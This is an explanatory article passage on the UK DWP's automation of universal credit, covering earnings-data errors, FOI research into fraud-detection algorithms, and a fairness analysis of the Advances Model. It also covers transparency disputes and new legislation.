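In Big Issue's *DWP's 'automation' of universal credit discriminates against single mums, researchers say*, Currie used another freedom of information response, which showed that nearly half of working claimants were single parents and just under 90% of those were women. Single mothers therefore made up about 40% of working claimants. Currie concluded that wrong earnings data, late childcare refunds and mismatched pay dates overwhelmingly affect them.

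The figures show who is exposed to the system's faults, but not that it treats single mothers worse than other working claimants. If 5% of all working claimants received a wrong payment, regardless of sex or family, single mothers would be about 40% of the people affected but would have the same risk as everyone else.

A rule that applies to everyone can still amount to indirect discrimination if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the public body can't justify it. There is reason to suspect that single parents are affected more heavily. They all have a work allowance to lose when two wages fall in one period, and many other workers don't. They are also more exposed to the childcare rules and have no partner's wage to fall back on. Testing this would require data on errors, corrections and losses by family type.

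The article also moves between the payment calculation and possible bias in fraud models, but evidence about one does not establish the other. The DWP did not address either issue in its reply. A spokesperson said the department was committed to reviewing UC "so it makes work pay and tackles poverty".

### Three remedies, and what the DWP has done

Bennett and colleagues recommend a more detailed breakdown of each payment, more contact with staff who have the knowledge and authority to correct it, and a faster dispute process. The new process would let claimants submit their own evidence and request a mandatory reconsideration if the DWP didn't adjust the award in time.

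Improving the statement is the easiest change to defend. It would have answered Alex's question, and Mears thinks similar changes would be fairly cheap. More staff would cost more and reduce the savings automation was meant to bring. The law already allows most of what the authors want on evidence, so the DWP could start by following its own guidance. It would have to accept some risk, because if it pays based on a payslip that HMRC later proves wrong, the claimant owes money. Tax credits had the same problem on a larger scale.

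The authors accept that none of these fixes would raise low benefit rates, relax the conditions on claimants or stop awards from changing every month. Nor would the fixes give claimants more time or savings to cope with a mistake.

In April 2026 Timms told Parliament that the DWP now identifies and corrects most cases of double monthly earnings automatically. A week later he said it still misses a small number because the claimant's circumstances are complex. The change should spare many monthly-paid workers a dispute, but it doesn't cover cases where the employer reports the wrong amount.

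The government's position on those errors has changed little. In 2021 Timms, then chair of the Commons Work and Pensions Committee, asked the DWP to look again at RTI's "technical shortcomings" (letters, Timms and Harra 2021). As a minister in December 2025, he said that HMRC was responsible for making employers report accurately and that the DWP had a process for correcting bad data. Claimants caught between their employer, HMRC and the DWP face the confusion over responsibility that Bennett and colleagues describe.

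The dispute process seems to have changed little. In *Fixing universal credit for families* (2026), a submission to the government's review of UC, the charity CPAG was still asking for clearer payment statements, a button for requesting a mandatory reconsideration, time limits and a better way to dispute earnings. CPAG's template letter cites reports of disputes taking up to three months. In its guide *How do I challenge a Universal Credit (UC) decision?*, reviewed in February 2026, the charity Turn2us still tells people to start an RTI dispute by leaving a note in their journal.

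LITRG advises claimants to ask for a formal decision and a mandatory reconsideration at the same time, so that they don't miss the deadline while the DWP investigates. Some employers may now pass on similar advice. *Important information about your payroll records* (2026) is a template from the payroll software company Staffology for telling staff about wrong pension figures. It tells staff to attach evidence and request a formal decision, which the DWP should issue within 14 days.

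## Fraud detection and data sharing, 2024 to 2026

When a claimant's request for an advance gets a high fraud score, neither the claimant nor the caseworker who checks the request sees the score, whereas a claimant with a payroll dispute can see the figure they think is wrong. Currie had wanted to study the DWP's fraud detection for years. In a talk hosted by mySociety, which runs the freedom of information website WhatDoTheyKnow, Currie said that people who knew the field better had warned that there was hardly any public information and that the DWP wouldn't talk.

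In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (2025), Currie and Alli Spring, a colleague at Edinburgh, analysed 51 freedom of information (FOI) requests that members of the public and charities had sent to the DWP between 2018 and 2024. They also collected the 44 internal documents that the DWP released in reply.

### What the 51 requests produced

Currie and Spring searched WhatDoTheyKnow for phrases such as "fraud DWP algorithm" and put the correspondence in date order. They read it alongside the annual reports and news stories that had prompted the requests. Public bodies sometimes worry about a "mosaic effect", in which someone does harm by combining pieces of harmless information. The researchers call their own approach a "good faith mosaic".

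For example, a requester obtained a heavily redacted data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a legally required study of the risks of a new use of personal data. This document, DPIA 1442, described a model trained on a selection of a million live cases. A later request produced DPIA 1442 again, this time with the title "Living together model". Together, the releases show that the DWP used these live claims to build a model for finding undeclared partners.

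The study covers only one website. Lawyers, journalists and charities also send requests directly, and they may be better at getting answers, so the results don't give the DWP's overall refusal rate. The documents are also the department's own account of its systems, which nobody outside the department has tested.

The DWP answered seven requests in full and 24 in part. It refused 16 and said it did not hold the information for the other four. Three of the seven requests answered in full concerned only the General Matching Service, a tool that checks claims for inconsistencies. The DWP based most refusals on section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects information whose release could harm law enforcement.

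Requesters can ask the DWP to review a refusal, then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act. In four cases the DWP released documents only after a complaint to the ICO. Two people who asked for DPIAs on the Advances Model, which scores requests for advances, got nothing. Two others received them after complaining, and one of these requesters waited 14 months from the first request.

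The DWP sometimes released documents without a complaint. It released two data protection impact assessments on its case reviews after a requester narrowed the question, and papers on a trial of bank data after an internal review. But it twice refused to release a fairness analysis that it gave to someone else in August 2024. This looks more like inconsistency than a plan. Either way, what people learned depended on how much time and legal knowledge they had.

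### Matching records

The released agreements, signed between 2016 and 2018, show where the DWP got data to compare with claims. The Land Registry supplied property records, the Home Office supplied immigration data, and the vehicle licensing agency supplied data that could help show who lived in a household. Student loan records could identify students, who usually cannot claim UC. The DWP also hired a credit reference agency to look for undeclared partners.

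A mismatch can have serious consequences. In January 2022 the MP Kate Osamor told Parliament about 29 constituents, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria, whose benefits had stopped while the DWP's Risk Review Team examined their claims. Currie and Spring cite a later parliamentary answer that listed 177,638 suspended claims, of which the DWP had reinstated 7,221, or about 4%. These figures don't show how many of the remaining claims were fraudulent, still awaiting a decision or abandoned by the claimant.

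The DWP told one requester that the Risk Review Team used data matching, not the Advances Model. These suspensions therefore can't be counted as that model's errors, although critics sometimes attribute them to AI.

### How the Advances Model works

The Advances Model went live in May 2022. The DWP trained it on past advance requests with known outcomes. It is a binary classifier that sorts new requests into "high risk" and "not high risk".

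When someone asks for an advance, the UC system sends details of the claim to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to a caseworker, who can approve the advance, refuse it or ask for more information. The system pays most other requests automatically, usually the same day, unless a different fraud check stops them.

Caseworkers also receive a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk. Nobody tells them which requests these are, or that any came from a model. The sample gives them less reason to assume that every case is suspicious, and lets the DWP look for fraud that the model missed.

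According to the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025, requests the model flagged were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a random sample. The DWP says it combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions" to make that sample. Presumably it took the same fraction of each group, so that the sample resembled requests as a whole. If half the sample had been high-risk requests, the ratio could not have exceeded two.

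A model can be 2.9 times better than chance and still flag mostly honest people. If 5% of all requests were fraudulent, 14.5% of the flagged ones would be. Most flagged requests would be fraudulent only if the overall rate were above 17%. The assessment doesn't give that rate. It estimates that the fraud and error remaining after the checks is between nothing and £60 million out of £800 million in advances, or at most 7.5% by value.

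When the DWP measures the model's success, it counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refuses the advance, so a mistaken refusal improves the model's apparent accuracy. Because past outcomes serve as training data, a mistaken refusal can also make the model more likely to flag similar people.

### Whom it flags

In February 2024 the DWP tested the live model for differences between groups. It gave the 11-page result to the Public Law Project, a legal charity. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, although the DWP had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

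The 2025 assessment is more useful because the DWP published its figures. The first two columns of numbers below come from the DWP. The third is their product, a rough comparison between groups of how often the model flagged a request and a caseworker then refused it. A value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral was correct | Flagged and refused, per request |
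|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data, so that figure means little.

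The DWP calls a result good if a group's referral rate and the share of its referrals that are correct are both higher, or both lower, than the comparison group's. Couples pass this test because both figures are lower for them than for single people. The label is questionable because the test ignores the size of the differences. The model referred couples 83% as often as single people, but referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct.

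The most worrying results are for people aged 55 to 65. The model referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were much less likely to be correct. In 2023 the National Audit Office reported that bias towards older claimants was expected, since fraudsters often say they are over 25 to get a higher payment. That can't explain these figures, because if fraudsters were behind the extra referrals of people over 55, more of those referrals should have been correct. However, a lower success rate doesn't prove bias, because one cut-off applied to everybody can produce different rates if one group's scores bunch just above it.

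Fairness by nationality is harder to judge. Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as referrals of UK nationals, which meets one common standard of fairness. But non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to be flagged and then cleared, which fails another. Retraining is unlikely to satisfy both standards while the underlying refusal rates differ, so the DWP has to decide how much extra checking of honest people it will accept.

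It has no figures for sex, ethnicity or disability as the law defines it, because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions. It also says that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality.

The DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" but said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. A year later the IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, examined the nationality question. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that officials visited the DWP, saw classified material, and were satisfied that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor.

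The IMA saw more than any campaigner has. But a model that doesn't use nationality can still flag one nationality more often if other details of a claim are associated with it. The IMA also concluded that EU citizens were at no greater risk of disadvantage. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the referral figures for non-UK nationals, unless a check that ends in approval doesn't count as a disadvantage.

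### Human review and secrecy

The DWP's main defence is that a person always decides what happens to a flagged request. This safeguard is better designed than critics sometimes acknowledge, because caseworkers don't know a request's score and so can't defer to it. But they see only the requests that reach them, so they can't correct an imbalance in who gets picked.

Checks also delay advances to honest claimants. The median delay was one day for flagged requests that caseworkers approved. That is short, but advances are meant for people who can't pay their bills, and the median doesn't show how long the longest waits were. It also excludes anyone a caseworker wrongly refused.

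The second defence is that openness would help fraudsters. Sir Peter Schofield, the DWP's permanent secretary, made this argument to MPs, according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. In December 2024 a minister, Andrew Western, gave the same reason for refusing to publish the equality assessment done before the model's launch, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024).

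In 2019 the DWP found people sharing instructions for advances fraud on social media, and a fraudster who knew which answers raised the model's score could change them. This is a good reason to hide the model's inputs and their weights, but a poor reason to hide its error rates, some of which the DWP has since published. Its 2025 figures show that the model refers people who report an illness little more than a third as often as others. That is surely more useful to a fraudster than the amount of training data, which the DWP still keeps secret.

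Political pressure seems to have changed the department's mind. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, found that the DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The DWP responded by promising to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. It published the analysis in July 2025, the same month as Currie and Spring's report.

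Secrecy can also hide evidence in the DWP's favour. In *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, the campaign group Foxglove found that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm it examined did not unfairly target disabled people, but it still thought the DWP should have published the information before using the system.

### The position in late 2026

Currie and Spring want the DWP to put its documents on the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard hub, a public register of algorithmic tools. Departments have had to use the standard since February 2024, but the DWP's first record, for a tool used in Employment and Support Allowance, appeared a year later.

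In January 2025 someone asked the DWP for the names of the AI tools it planned to register. The DWP refused because it intended to publish them eventually. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2025), dated 24 September, the Commissioner ordered it to release the list within 30 days. Some of the tools were already in use, and he did not think it reasonable to make the public wait with no set date.

The record for the Advances Model followed on 16 December 2025, more than three and a half years after the model went live. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* entry confirms the basic process but withholds 17 items under section 31. These include the model's name, although it is also the page's title, as well as how often the DWP uses the model and how complete the training data are.

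In its 2025 assessment, the DWP said the Advances Model was its only machine-learning model in large-scale live use. The FOI documents list four others then in pilot, covering undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing and undeclared capital.

The next large use of machine learning may be in Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check UC claims already being paid. The DWP had earlier told an FOI requester that these reviews used automation but no machine learning. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose cases, with staff still making every decision.

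The month before, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the results varied by protected characteristic. Lilian Greenwood, answering for the DWP, gave no figures and said that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Her answer is consistent with the test, because a reviewer comes after the model and before any investigator. But few readers would learn from it that AI helps decide whose claim gets checked.

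Errors in selecting people for review could matter more than errors in flagging advances. Someone whose advance request is wrongly flagged usually waits an extra day for a loan, while someone wrongly selected for review has to produce documents to keep an income they already depend on. One man told campaigners that his review caused "psychological strain". According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the DWP expects to review more than two million people by the end of the decade.

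The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 gave the DWP new powers against fraud. Credit Connect's *DWP faces scrutiny over bank account check powers* (2026) reports that since December 2025 the department has been able to compel banks to supply information about claimants' eligibility. This allows data matching on a much larger scale than in earlier trials, which used bank data to look for undeclared savings and for people claiming from abroad.

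The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the general restriction on important decisions made entirely by software. Organisations can now make more of these decisions if they tell the people affected, let them challenge the result and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. The DWP's promise that a person will check each flagged advance therefore depends more on the department's own policy than it did before the Act.

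### Purpose, control and the campaigners

Currie and Spring ask the DWP to publish its DPIAs and fairness analyses, even in redacted form, and to give the same answer to everyone who makes the same request. They don't ask it to stop using data. With Vicky Gorton, Currie has also studied what benefit recipients in Scotland think of data sharing, and on what conditions they would accept it.

The same records can also help find people who receive too little. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP follow-up* (2026) puts underpayments at £4.9 billion in 2024–25, up from £4.2 billion the year before, against overpayments of £9.5 billion. A search for unclaimed entitlement would still need safeguards, but a false match would be much less likely to leave someone unable to pay their rent than one in a fraud check.

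Currie gives campaigners most of the credit for uncovering these systems, saying in the mySociety talk that civil society is "way ahead of us researchers". Campaigners have also used Currie's work. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Automating Universal Credit research cited in major reports*, Amnesty International quoted the *First Monday* article on UC's monthly timetable in a report on digital welfare and human rights. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, drew extensively on the FOI study for *Suspicion by Design*, its report on the DWP's algorithms.

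Big Brother Watch goes further than Currie and Spring by demanding a halt to any tool with unexplained bias. If applied strictly, that demand would probably stop the Advances Model until the DWP could explain the model's results for older claimants. The two reports should not count as independent confirmation of each other, since they rely on many of the same documents, and Currie and Spring thank Jake Hurfurt, the lead author of *Suspicion by Design*, for supporting their project.
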